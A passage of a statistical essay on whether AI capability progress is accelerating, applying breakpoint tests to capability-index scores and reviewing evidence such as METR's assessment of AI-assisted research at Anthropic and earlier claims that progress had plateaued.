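
The other is hindsight. Cross-validation hides later data from the fitting procedure but not from the people who choose the curves. The first ECI window ends in June 2024, three months before the first reasoning model came out. A forecaster at that date had no data on reasoning models and no particular reason to expect a jump. Epoch AI included the split in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to have been important, so the split succeeds partly because it was chosen with that knowledge. Models released after April 2026 provide a cleaner test, because nobody had seen their scores when Epoch AI drew up the list.

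## Testing whether the pace has changed

Among the 13 record reasoning models on the ECI, a line fitted to those up to and including GPT-5 Pro rises 12.7 points a year, and a line fitted to the later ones rises 17.4. Two lines fitted to noisy data almost never have the same slope, even when nothing has changed, so the test is how often a steady trend would produce a gap this large.

The *breakpoint* is the date of the split. The *slope ratio* is the rate after the breakpoint divided by the rate before it, here 17.4 ÷ 12.7 = 1.37. The ratio doesn't account for scatter or the number of points, so it isn't enough on its own to determine whether the pace has changed.

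### A break at a date chosen in advance

The usual tool is an F-test, which economists know in this form as the Chow test:

1. Fit one line to all $n$ points and add up the squared distances from it. Call the total $S_1$.
2. Fit a separate line on each side of the breakpoint and add up the squared distances from both. Call this total $S_2$. It can't be larger than $S_1$, because the two lines are free to copy the single one.
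3. Compare the improvement with the scatter that remains:

$$F = \frac{(S_1 - S_2)/2}{S_2/(n-4)} .$$

The 2 is the number of extra coefficients, since two lines have four and one line has two. If the trend never changed and the scatter follows a bell curve, $F$ will usually be around 1.

For the split after GPT-5 Pro, Epoch AI's scores give $S_1$ = 14.71 and $S_2$ = 10.45. The improvement per coefficient is 2.13, the remaining scatter is 10.45 ÷ 9 = 1.16, and $F$ is 1.83. With 13 points, a steady trend would produce an $F$ above 4.26 about 5% of the time and an $F$ of 1.83 or more about 21% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a change.

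The lack of a statistically significant difference between the two slopes doesn't show that the pace stayed the same. The gap between them is 4.7 points a year, with a 95% margin of error of 5.8, so the later pace could be slightly slower than the earlier one or almost twice as fast. If the pace had doubled at that date, a test on the two slopes would almost certainly have detected it, but the test would have detected a 50% rise only about three times in five.

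The choice of date also favours acceleration, because GPT-5 Pro lies further below the line through all 13 models than any other model. Without it, the first slope is 14.0, the second is 17.4, and $F$ is only 1.3. Including GPT-5 Pro at the end of the first part lowers the first slope to 12.7. Including it at the start of the second part raises the second slope to 18.3 and $F$ to 3.8.

The 4.26 threshold is valid only if someone picked the date before looking at the chart and based it on something other than the scores, such as a product launch or a change in training methods.

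### Why searching for the best date produces false alarms

Often nobody has a date in mind, so the analyst tries many and keeps the one that fits best. These are the results for every split of the 13 models that leaves at least three on each side:

| Split after | Rate before | Rate after | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.5 | 14.6 | 0.1 |
| o3 | 15.6 | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| o3-pro | 14.4 | 16.7 | 1.8 |
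| GPT-5 | 14.0 | 18.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 12.7 | 17.4 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.6 | 16.7 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 13.1 | 18.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 13.1 | 15.0 | 2.2 |

All eight show a faster pace afterwards, which looks more impressive than it is because neighbouring splits share most of their models. (The split after o3 has nearly equal slopes but an $F$ of 1.8. The two lines don't meet there, and the test reacts to jumps as well as to changes of slope.)

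The best split comes after GPT-5, with an $F$ of 3.8. If this were the only split tested, a steady trend would have a 6.4% chance of producing an $F$ of at least 3.8, which is close to the usual standard for significance. But this is the largest of eight $F$ values, and the chance that at least one would be this large by luck could be as high as 8 × 6.4%, or 51%. The true figure is lower because the eight tests overlap, but it is certainly well above 6.4%.

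Even if the trend is steady, the search returns a breakpoint, the date where the scatter happens to look most like a bend. The analyst therefore needs a threshold for the largest $F$ in the whole search. The econometrician Donald Andrews published such thresholds in 1993. For two coefficients and a long record, searching the middle 70% of the dates raises the 5% threshold from 3.0 to about 5.9.

Andrews's tables don't cover regressions on time itself, which is what a capability trend is. For two lines that have to meet at the breakpoint, an upper limit derived by the statistician Robert Davies is more suitable. If the points are evenly spaced and the search covers the middle 80% of the period, it works out as

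$$P \le 2\big(1-\Phi(c)\big) + 1.21\,e^{-c^2/2} .$$

Here $c$ is the change in slope at the best date, measured in standard errors, and $\Phi(c)$ is the share of a bell curve below $c$. The first term is the ordinary false-alarm rate for a single date, and the second is the false-alarm rate added by searching for the best date. At the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors, the first term is 5% and the total is 23%. Reducing the total to 5% requires a cut-off of 2.6 standard errors. A wider search makes the 1.21 larger.

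With only a dozen irregular points, simulation is safer than either formula. An analyst can draw a few thousand artificial series from the single fitted line, using the real dates and the observed scatter, then run the same search on each and record its largest $F$. The corrected probability is the share of artificial series whose largest $F$ equals or exceeds that of the real series.

### How much an alarm is worth

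Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how well a searched breakpoint detects an acceleration. They created artificial models whose true capability rose by 0.55 units a year until a chosen date and faster afterwards, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. A typical run had 600 models and 30 benchmarks, with each model scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The team then estimated capability from the scores alone, as the real index does, and fitted two lines to the record models with the breakpoint left free. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the second slope to the first exceeded a threshold, which was 2 in the main case.

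At moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

When tested on data with no acceleration, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

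The method probably detects changes quickly because it reacts to one or two new records, which also makes it raise false alarms when those records are lucky. In the real data a new record arrives every 53 days on average, so two or three months bring only one or two. A fixed threshold for the slope ratio makes the false alarms worse, because a ratio of 2 from five scattered points counts as much as a ratio of 2 from fifty. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

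How far an alarm should change someone's mind also depends on how likely a change was beforehand. Suppose that 20% of such periods contain a real doubling of the pace and that the method catches 90% of those. (Both figures are assumptions.) Out of 100 periods, 20 contain a real change, and 18 of them set off the alarm. The other 80 contain none, but at a 38% false-alarm rate about 30 of them set it off too. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

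$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.38} = \frac{0.18}{0.484} \approx 37\% .$$

Other false-alarm rates give very different answers:

| False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 5% | 82% |
| 14% | 62% |
| 38% | 37% |
| 54% | 29% |

A negative result is more informative here than an alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance of a real doubling falls from 20% to about 4%. Someone who started out thinking a change was 50% likely should be 70% confident after an alarm at the 38% false-alarm rate, so people with different starting beliefs can reasonably disagree about the same alarm.

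### The break of April 2024

Ho and colleagues' method put the breakpoint in April 2024 when applied to the real record-setting models from 2023 on. The pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That ratio of 1.95 is just below their threshold of 2, so by their rule it does not count as a detected acceleration. With older models included, the ratio was about 1.7 and the break came in mid-2024.

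Epoch AI later examined the same question with data up to December 2025. It extended the index back to December 2021, which gave 17 record models. For each of 5,000 possible breakpoints, it fitted two lines that meet at that date. The best fit put the breakpoint at 8 April 2024, with gains of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is 1.85, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. The interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

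Epoch AI compared the two lines with a single one using AIC and BIC, two measures that improve with a closer fit and worsen with extra coefficients. The two lines scored better on both. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, the two lines scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%.

These measures penalize the breakpoint as if it were an ordinary coefficient, which is too small a penalty after a search through 5,000 dates. If April 2024 had been fixed in advance, a steady trend would produce such a bend only about 0.7% of the time. The small-sample version of Davies's limit raises that to roughly 5%. The break is still more likely than not to be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it would be at 0.7%.

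The frontier also never really kept to the earlier rate of 8.3. The record rose by 14.6 points in the 97 days from DeepMind's Gopher to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, by 7.2 in the following year, up to GPT-4, and by only 0.8 in the year after that. The line averages a fast rise and a slower period, so it misses Gopher by 5.9 points on one side and GPT-3.5 by 6.5 on the other. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, though it found that leaving those models out doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

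The estimated date of the bend, April 2024, is five months before the first reasoning models, and even the end of the interval, 19 August, falls before their release. This doesn't mean that something else must have sped up progress in the spring, because a fit whose two lines have to meet can't show a jump. When o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for other models. A joined fit can only reach that height by steepening early, so a jump in September will tend to appear as a bend some months before.

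### A break at the arrival of reasoning models

The September 2026 analysis by Epoch AI fits separate lines to the record-setting models with and without reasoning, so it does not need to search for a breakpoint or make the lines meet. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves had already favoured this split.

The slopes are 14.2 and 6.4 points a year, with standard errors of 0.6 and 1.2. The gap between them is almost six standard errors, far more than a search could produce by luck. Without GPT-4, the unusually strong first model, the gap shrinks to 3.4 points a year. But the nine remaining models lie so close to their line that this gap is still more than four standard errors, which is strong evidence of a speed-up.

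Two earlier reservations still apply. Epoch AI chose this split with hindsight, and a standard error doesn't account for the possibility that harder benchmarks distorted the scale at about the same time.

Even so, the evidence for a change of pace in 2024 is much stronger than the evidence for another change between September 2024 and June 2026. No split of the 13 models from that later period reaches even the uncorrected threshold.

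### Mythos Preview and the power of one point

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners. The model's system card, the developer's report on its abilities and risks, was the first in which Anthropic used a slope ratio to watch for acceleration. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ones.

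Anthropic fitted two lines to its own record models and tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6.

Nearly all of this range comes from one score, Mythos Preview's, which was about 5.8 points above the line through the earlier models. That line rises by 13.6 points a year. If the breakpoint is set at Opus 4.5, released 134 days before Mythos Preview, the extra 5.8 points add 16 points a year to the slope. If it is set at Opus 4.6, released only 61 days before, they add 35. A later breakpoint spreads the same surplus over less time, so the acceleration looks larger.

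Anthropic acknowledged that few of its benchmarks were hard enough for the new model, which made the score very uncertain, and that a different reasonable selection of tests could have changed it. It repeated the analysis without whole families of benchmarks. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it comes out. This last check is useful for anyone following a trend in real time. Anthropic concluded that its trend had bent upwards, though the amount varied a lot between versions of the analysis, and said it didn't know whether the faster pace would continue.

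The first hint came nine days later, when Claude Opus 4.7 scored only about 1.0 point above the old line, within the normal scatter. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi observed that it was almost exactly on the trend, which suggests that Mythos Preview's surplus came from its greater size.

Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope ratio, however, because the calculation uses only record scores and Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview. Any test for a break that uses only record models has this weakness. One unusually high score can suggest that the pace has changed, and the ordinary scores that follow can't correct this, because they don't count until one of them sets a new record.

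The Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 results together fit a one-off jump for a larger class of model better than a faster pace for all models. The public index also supports this reading, since the next Anthropic model to set a record there, Claude Fable 5 in June, scored only 0.5 points above Epoch AI's line. Opus 4.7 doesn't prove that Mythos Preview was a fluke, however, because Opus 4.7 was a smaller model and came out too soon to have gained much from its predecessor's help with research.

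### Claude Fable 5.2 against the September line

On 9 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the public ECI. The trend line Epoch AI fitted in September gave 167.9 for that date, with a 90% range that reached up to 173.9. The model was about 6 points above the line, or about five months ahead of it, and at the upper edge of the range. If the old trend still held, only about one record in twenty would score above that range.

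It was also the second high score in a row. GPT-6 Astra, whose launch Latent Space covered at the start of September, scored 169. That was 3.7 points above the line, which was at 165.3, but inside the range, which reached 170.8.

An F-test can use these two models even though two points are too few to give a second line any scatter. Fit one line to the original 13 models, add the two new ones, refit, and see how much worse the fit becomes. The sum of squared distances jumps from 14.7 to 42.9, which gives

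$$F = \frac{(42.9 - 14.7)/2}{14.7/11} \approx 10.6 .$$

The observed value exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.98, and a steady trend would produce a value that high only about 0.3% of the time. The split date is also fair, because Epoch AI closed its data on 1 September, before it had a score for either model.

The F-test result looks much more decisive than Epoch AI's own range, which Fable 5.2 barely touched, because the F-test treats every score as exact. Epoch AI's range allows for errors in the index that affect many models at once.

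The comparison also depends on whether 174 is on the same scale as the September line. Epoch AI still sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. But its November change of method moved the scores of strong models by about 1 point on average, and the two fixed scores constrain the scores of models far above 150 the least.

Scores also change between updates even when the method stays the same. In June 2026, according to ProPakistani, Epoch AI listed Claude Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. By September, their scores had risen to 162.5 and 161.7. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 154.0 in December 2025 to 153.1.

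The verdict depends on how much the new method raised the two recent scores. If it raised both by 1 point, subtracting that point lowers $F$ to 7.0, still well above the threshold. If it raised them by 3 points, $F$ falls to 2.4 and the case for a break disappears. A 3-point shift is plausible, since the two scores that have appeared for GPT-6 Astra, 166 and 169, differ by that much. Recalculating the scores of all the record models with the new method and fitting the line again would resolve the problem.

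People run this kind of test when a striking score comes out, which is a form of searching for a change in pace even if they chose the split date fairly.

The two scores are reasonable evidence that the best models of autumn 2026 were above the old trend, but poor evidence about the new rate of progress. Fable 5.2's 6-point surplus is about as large as Mythos Preview's on Anthropic's scale, where the next model fell back. However, there are now independent reasons to expect a faster pace. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Someone who accepts that estimate should start with a prior above 20%, and the two scores should then leave them more confident that the pace has changed.

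Comparing later records with predictions made now can distinguish between the possibilities. If the frontier returns to the old trend line, the record should barely move until mid-April 2027, when that line reaches 174. If autumn 2026 brought a one-off jump and the old pace continues from the higher level, the record should be near 180 by that date. If the pace has doubled, it should be near 186.

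## Finding the cause of a change of pace

Choosing between the three forecasts for April 2027 requires knowing why GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 scored so high, which can't be read from a fitted line. The slope after a break is the average pace over the months since, so it describes what developers have already achieved. Whether they can keep up that pace depends on what produced it and how much of that is left.

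Most proposed explanations involve one of four causes. The table shows how each would affect a hypothetical index that used to gain 10 points a year. All four produce the same result in the first year.

| Cause | Gain in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump of 10 points | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| New method scaled up from a small base | 20 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Faster growth of inputs, for two years | 20 | 20 | 10 |
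| AI speeding up AI research | 20 | 30 | 45 |

After a one-off jump, such as a move to a larger class of model, the trend line stays higher but returns to its old slope. A new method brings fast gains while developers raise its share of the budget, then slower gains when that share has little room left to grow. Faster growth of inputs (computing power, data, staff) makes the line steeper for as long as spending keeps growing at the new rate. If each AI system speeds up the research behind the next, the slope keeps rising. The 50% yearly rise in the last row is arbitrary.

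The slope keeps rising only if better models bring a larger speed-up in research, and by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If AI tools double the speed of research in 2026 and still only double it in 2028, the trend would be a straight line at twice the old slope, just as with faster growth of inputs.

### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

A one-off jump, worth about nine months of progress at the older pace, explains part of the speed-up in 2024, but it can't explain why the line for reasoning models is also steeper. Faster growth of inputs doesn't explain the change well either, since training compute had been growing about fivefold a year since 2020. AI help is also an unlikely cause, because the models available before September 2024 could reliably do only short programming tasks.

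A new method fits best because, as Ord pointed out, reinforcement learning started with almost no compute. Suppose it began with 1% as much compute as pre-training and grew 100-fold a year, while pre-training grew fivefold. It would catch up after about 18 months, in early 2026. After that it could grow only about as fast as the whole budget, or roughly fivefold a year. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability, the yearly gain from reinforcement learning would then fall from two of those amounts to 0.7. Different starting figures would change the date of the slowdown but would not prevent it.

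No slowdown had appeared in the overall trend by late 2026, even though reinforcement learning may have used as much compute as pre-training as early as Grok 4. If the gains from reinforcement learning did shrink, gains from something else, such as larger base models, replaced them.

The kind of task that improved is better evidence for the reinforcement learning explanation. Epoch AI found the acceleration in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but not on WeirdML. A general speed-up in research should have improved WeirdML results too. But developers also began to use more compute per answer in the same months, so the benchmark data can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

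### Todd's review of spring 2026

Claude Mythos Preview reopened the question. On Anthropic's own index it represented about six months of progress in two. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations:

- The score was a fluke, or Anthropic had caught up after lagging on the index.
- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which brings later gains forward but can't continue at that rate. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as its predecessor, so it may have been about five times as large.
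- Models had learned general skills of planning and correcting errors, which would carry over from tasks of several weeks to tasks of several months.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast.

Todd found the first two explanations most plausible. The third would also produce a rising slope on tests of long tasks, even if research had not sped up. One reader objected that a junior programmer who can handle a multi-week feature can't necessarily guide a million-line project.

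The catch-up explanation depends on comparing Anthropic with other companies. Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale and found that Claude had moved from well below OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them, with no acceleration for the field as a whole. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, preferred to compare Claude models with each other. Mythos Preview presumably had the same weaknesses that had lowered earlier Claude models' scores on the index, so he thought its higher score should count as a break in Anthropic's trend. Both arguments use Anthropic's own scores, so Naam's conversion isn't a second measurement.

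Todd's favourite measure was revenue, because companies can't easily game it and customers who pay more are probably getting more useful work. The combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. That looks like acceleration even on a log scale.

But a total can accelerate when none of its parts do. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose OpenAI starts with 90% of the combined revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while Anthropic starts with 10% and grows tenfold. The total then grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, simply because the faster company makes up more of it. Todd therefore wanted to see whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold once it had most of the revenue,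 or slow to OpenAI's rate. (Its annualised growth of 81-fold in the first quarter of 2026 means that revenue tripled in three months, which he thought it lacked the compute to sustain.)

Revenue avoids the problems of saturated tests and arbitrary units, but it is less helpful as a guide to causes because it pays for compute. Rising sales can result from better models and can also make inputs grow faster later on. Todd also noticed that the price of renting AI chips rose 30% over four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. The cause of that rise is also unclear, because either algorithms that make each chip more valuable or a popular product could push the price up.

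He also proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases landed above the ECI trend. Claude Fable 5 landed barely above it, but the autumn models landed well above it.

### How much faster AI makes AI research

Experts disagree about whether AI help will speed up progress much. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automating AI research, describes some observers who expect full automation and rapid acceleration, and others who see today's tools as a mundane extension of existing software.

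Part of the dispute is about how to get from faster workers to faster progress. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. He applied three discounts:

1. Engineering is only part of the work of research.
2. Labour is only one input to better algorithms, and compute for experiments is another.
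3. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, with the rest coming from more training compute and data.

A power law is a simple way to compare such estimates:

$$\text{speed-up of progress} = (\text{speed-up of labour})^{\lambda} .$$

Greenblatt's figures imply a $\lambda$ between 0.30 and 0.39, so labour would have to become 6 to 10 times as fast to double the pace of progress. Anthropic was more sceptical in April 2026. Its staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift, which implies a 40-fold speed-up and a $\lambda$ of 0.19. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the real gain was probably well below fourfold, and that a 40-fold gain would far more than double the pace.

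There are good reasons to distrust the staff's figure. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools made them faster. Those tools dated from early 2025, and a later study ran into selection problems. METR (2026) suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, with higher pay so that more developers would follow the rules. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. It criticised the report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it.

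Counting output avoids asking people how productive they feel. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that it was producing eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula gives a total gain of $8^{0.5}$, or 2.8-fold. Every model he tried gave a gain of more than twofold. With Greenblatt's values of $\lambda$, a 2.8-fold gain would make overall progress about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

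The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. One reader replied that his team now tested more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November. Four METR researchers had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic let them interview staff and gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and data on pre-training, reinforcement learning and training compute.

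METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public support is that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR describes the same speedup as Anthropic making as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

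Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone can reasonably be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview and no change of slope. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) He argues that three unreleased models rule out this reading. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Adding newer models also raised the estimated speed-up above the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5.

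In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports that Toby Ord offered a compromise between the two readings. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and after allowing for a one-off jump, Ord found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted.

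A slope ratio can also be high because the earlier slope was unusually low. METR warned that this might be true of Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025. If the normal pace was 25% higher than the measured one, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.5. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones, which would fit a company that was catching up. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

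METR's best guess was that AI help caused about 80% of the speed-up as of October 2026. If the pace doubled, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without that help. The public case for this has several parts:

- METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster.
- Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted.
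- The change began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.
- The share of Anthropic's research that Claude carried out from start to finish, under human supervision, rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter by August.
- Staff who used the best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive.

The timing is suggestive, but estimates of when a trend changed pace are often uncertain by many months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the 12-fold figure very weak evidence, because employees answered quick polls on Slack and one person's gain doesn't carry over to a whole company. Taken literally, the figure would imply progress 2.1 to 2.6 times as fast with Greenblatt's values of $\lambda$ and 1.6 times as fast with Anthropic's. A doubling is therefore arithmetically possible,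 but the gain could be much smaller if the staff exaggerated.

Much of the argument works by elimination, which outsiders can't check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw nothing likely to halt progress within 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked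 out. Should they be?* (2026) thought the report was "missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also called for far more concrete evidence.

It is also unclear how far the speed-up extends beyond easily graded tasks. Naam found that from June to October, the length of tasks that AI could complete in OpenAI's own work with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than benchmark extrapolations implied. Benchmarks can also understate progress. METR pointed out that improvement in mathematics scores had hardly sped up even as AI was solving famous open problems.

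### Anthropic's two statements

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that the gains it could identify behind Mythos Preview came from human research. It had interviewed the people involved, who said the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive.

This doesn't contradict METR, because the April statement covers work that Anthropic finished before Mythos Preview existed, while the 80% figure is for October. METR also thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The 1.9 averages over a year that includes Mythos Preview, so the two accounts together imply that at least part of the measured speed-up came from something other than AI help.

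Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration at two years of progress in one year. In August the company reported a speed-up of less than two times. METR later calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures, with an uncertainty far larger than the gap between 1.97 and two. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The filing therefore shows what Anthropic expects, but it doesn't add a new measurement to METR's.

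### Observations that would separate the causes

Comparing models of the same size would test for a one-off jump. If larger size caused the jump, successive models of that larger size should improve at the old pace. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 11.5 points more than Claude Fable 5 had five months earlier, a rate of 27 points a year. If the two are about the same size, that is too fast to fit the old pace. Even if the change in Epoch AI's method accounts for 3 of those points, the rate is still 20 points a year. However, one pair of models is a very small sample.

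To judge whether reinforcement learning caused a change of pace, it helps to look at the trend in pre-training alone. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI published the history of its models' *perplexity* in November 2026 and called on other developers to do the same. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the pre-training loss. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. If perplexity stays on its old trend while benchmark scores speed up, the extra gains probably come from later training or longer reasoning. If perplexity also starts to fall faster, larger or better pre-training is the more likely cause.

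Readers can use companies' accounts to test the effect of inputs, because spending on compute won't always grow at the same rate. If the pace of progress falls soon after spending growth does, that would suggest inputs were driving it, whereas a steady pace would suggest better methods, whether people or AI systems found them.

If AI help is speeding up research, the speed-up should grow with each generation of model, after allowing for compute and staff, and be largest at the companies with the best tools. Greenblatt guessed in *My picture of the present in AI* that Google DeepMind was getting much less of a speed-up than its rivals because its models were worse at coding. That would make it a natural comparison, but the comparison fails if its researchers use Anthropic's models, which he thought possible. A developer could run a cleaner test by randomly assigning research teams to use either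 its newest model or last year's for a few weeks and counting the improvements each group finds.

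## How earlier readings of the trend turned out

Many past judgements about the pace of AI are now old enough to check. The ones below are public and dated, were based on a few results, and could be contradicted by later ones. Complaints such as "AI is overhyped" are left out because no score could refute them. Judgements qualify whether they turned out right or wrong. The S-curve with an inflection point in June 2025, which later models exceeded, would also qualify.

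### Plateau calls

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, made the best-known claim of a plateau in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus on 10 March 2022. He noted that GPT-3 had predicted that someone who drank cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it would die, and that a program built on hand-written rules had beaten the best deep learning entries by 3 to 1 at NetHack, a dungeon game. He also cited tests of models larger than GPT-3, which suggested that scaling was faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He concluded that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", a claim barely specific enough to check.

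OpenAI released GPT-3.5 the same month and GPT-4 a year later, and the ECI record rose 7.2 points between the two releases. Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. That narrower claim is still unsettled, but the essay also suggested that returns were already diminishing.

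Two years later, Marcus had better evidence. In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, he plotted MMLU scores and found huge jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only a small one to the new GPT-4 Turbo. Because MMLU scores were nearing their ceiling, he also checked Connections, a New York Times word puzzle on which models had plenty of room to improve, and found the same pattern. Five to seven recent models had reached GPT-4's level, and none was decisively ahead. He wrote that the wall he had warned about in 2022 might "finally be approaching", conceding that it hadn't yet arrived.

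This was right about the previous year, since the ECI record rose by only 0.8 points in the year after GPT-4, but as a forecast it failed within five months. When OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, the record stood about 10 points above GPT-4's score. Epoch AI's two-line fit later put the start of the faster pace at 8 April 2024, the same month as the essay. Marcus did correctly identify an error in a popular post, which claimed that capabilities were doubling every 5 to 14 months. The study behind the post had measured how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance was halving.

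In November 2024 the evidence came from inside the companies. NDTV's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reported that OpenAI's large new model, Orion, was a smaller step up than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5. It also reported that Google's next Gemini had fallen short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had improved less than it should have, given its size and cost. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* cited Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had told Reuters that the results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Marcus, in *CONFIRMED*, took the reports about Orion as proof of his April claim.

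The claim about larger training runs held up well at first. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which scored 5 points below o1, and Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus. But AI progress as a whole did not slow along with pre-training. OpenAI's first reasoning models had already been out for two months when the Bloomberg story appeared, and the story mentions o1 near the end. Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* objected that pre-training is only one part of development and that it was premature to doubt rapid progress. That objection was correct, as the ECI record rose by 13 points between o1-mini and GPT-5. Even the claim about larger training runs may have stopped being true in 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview, probably a much larger model than its predecessor, scored far above Anthropic's trend.

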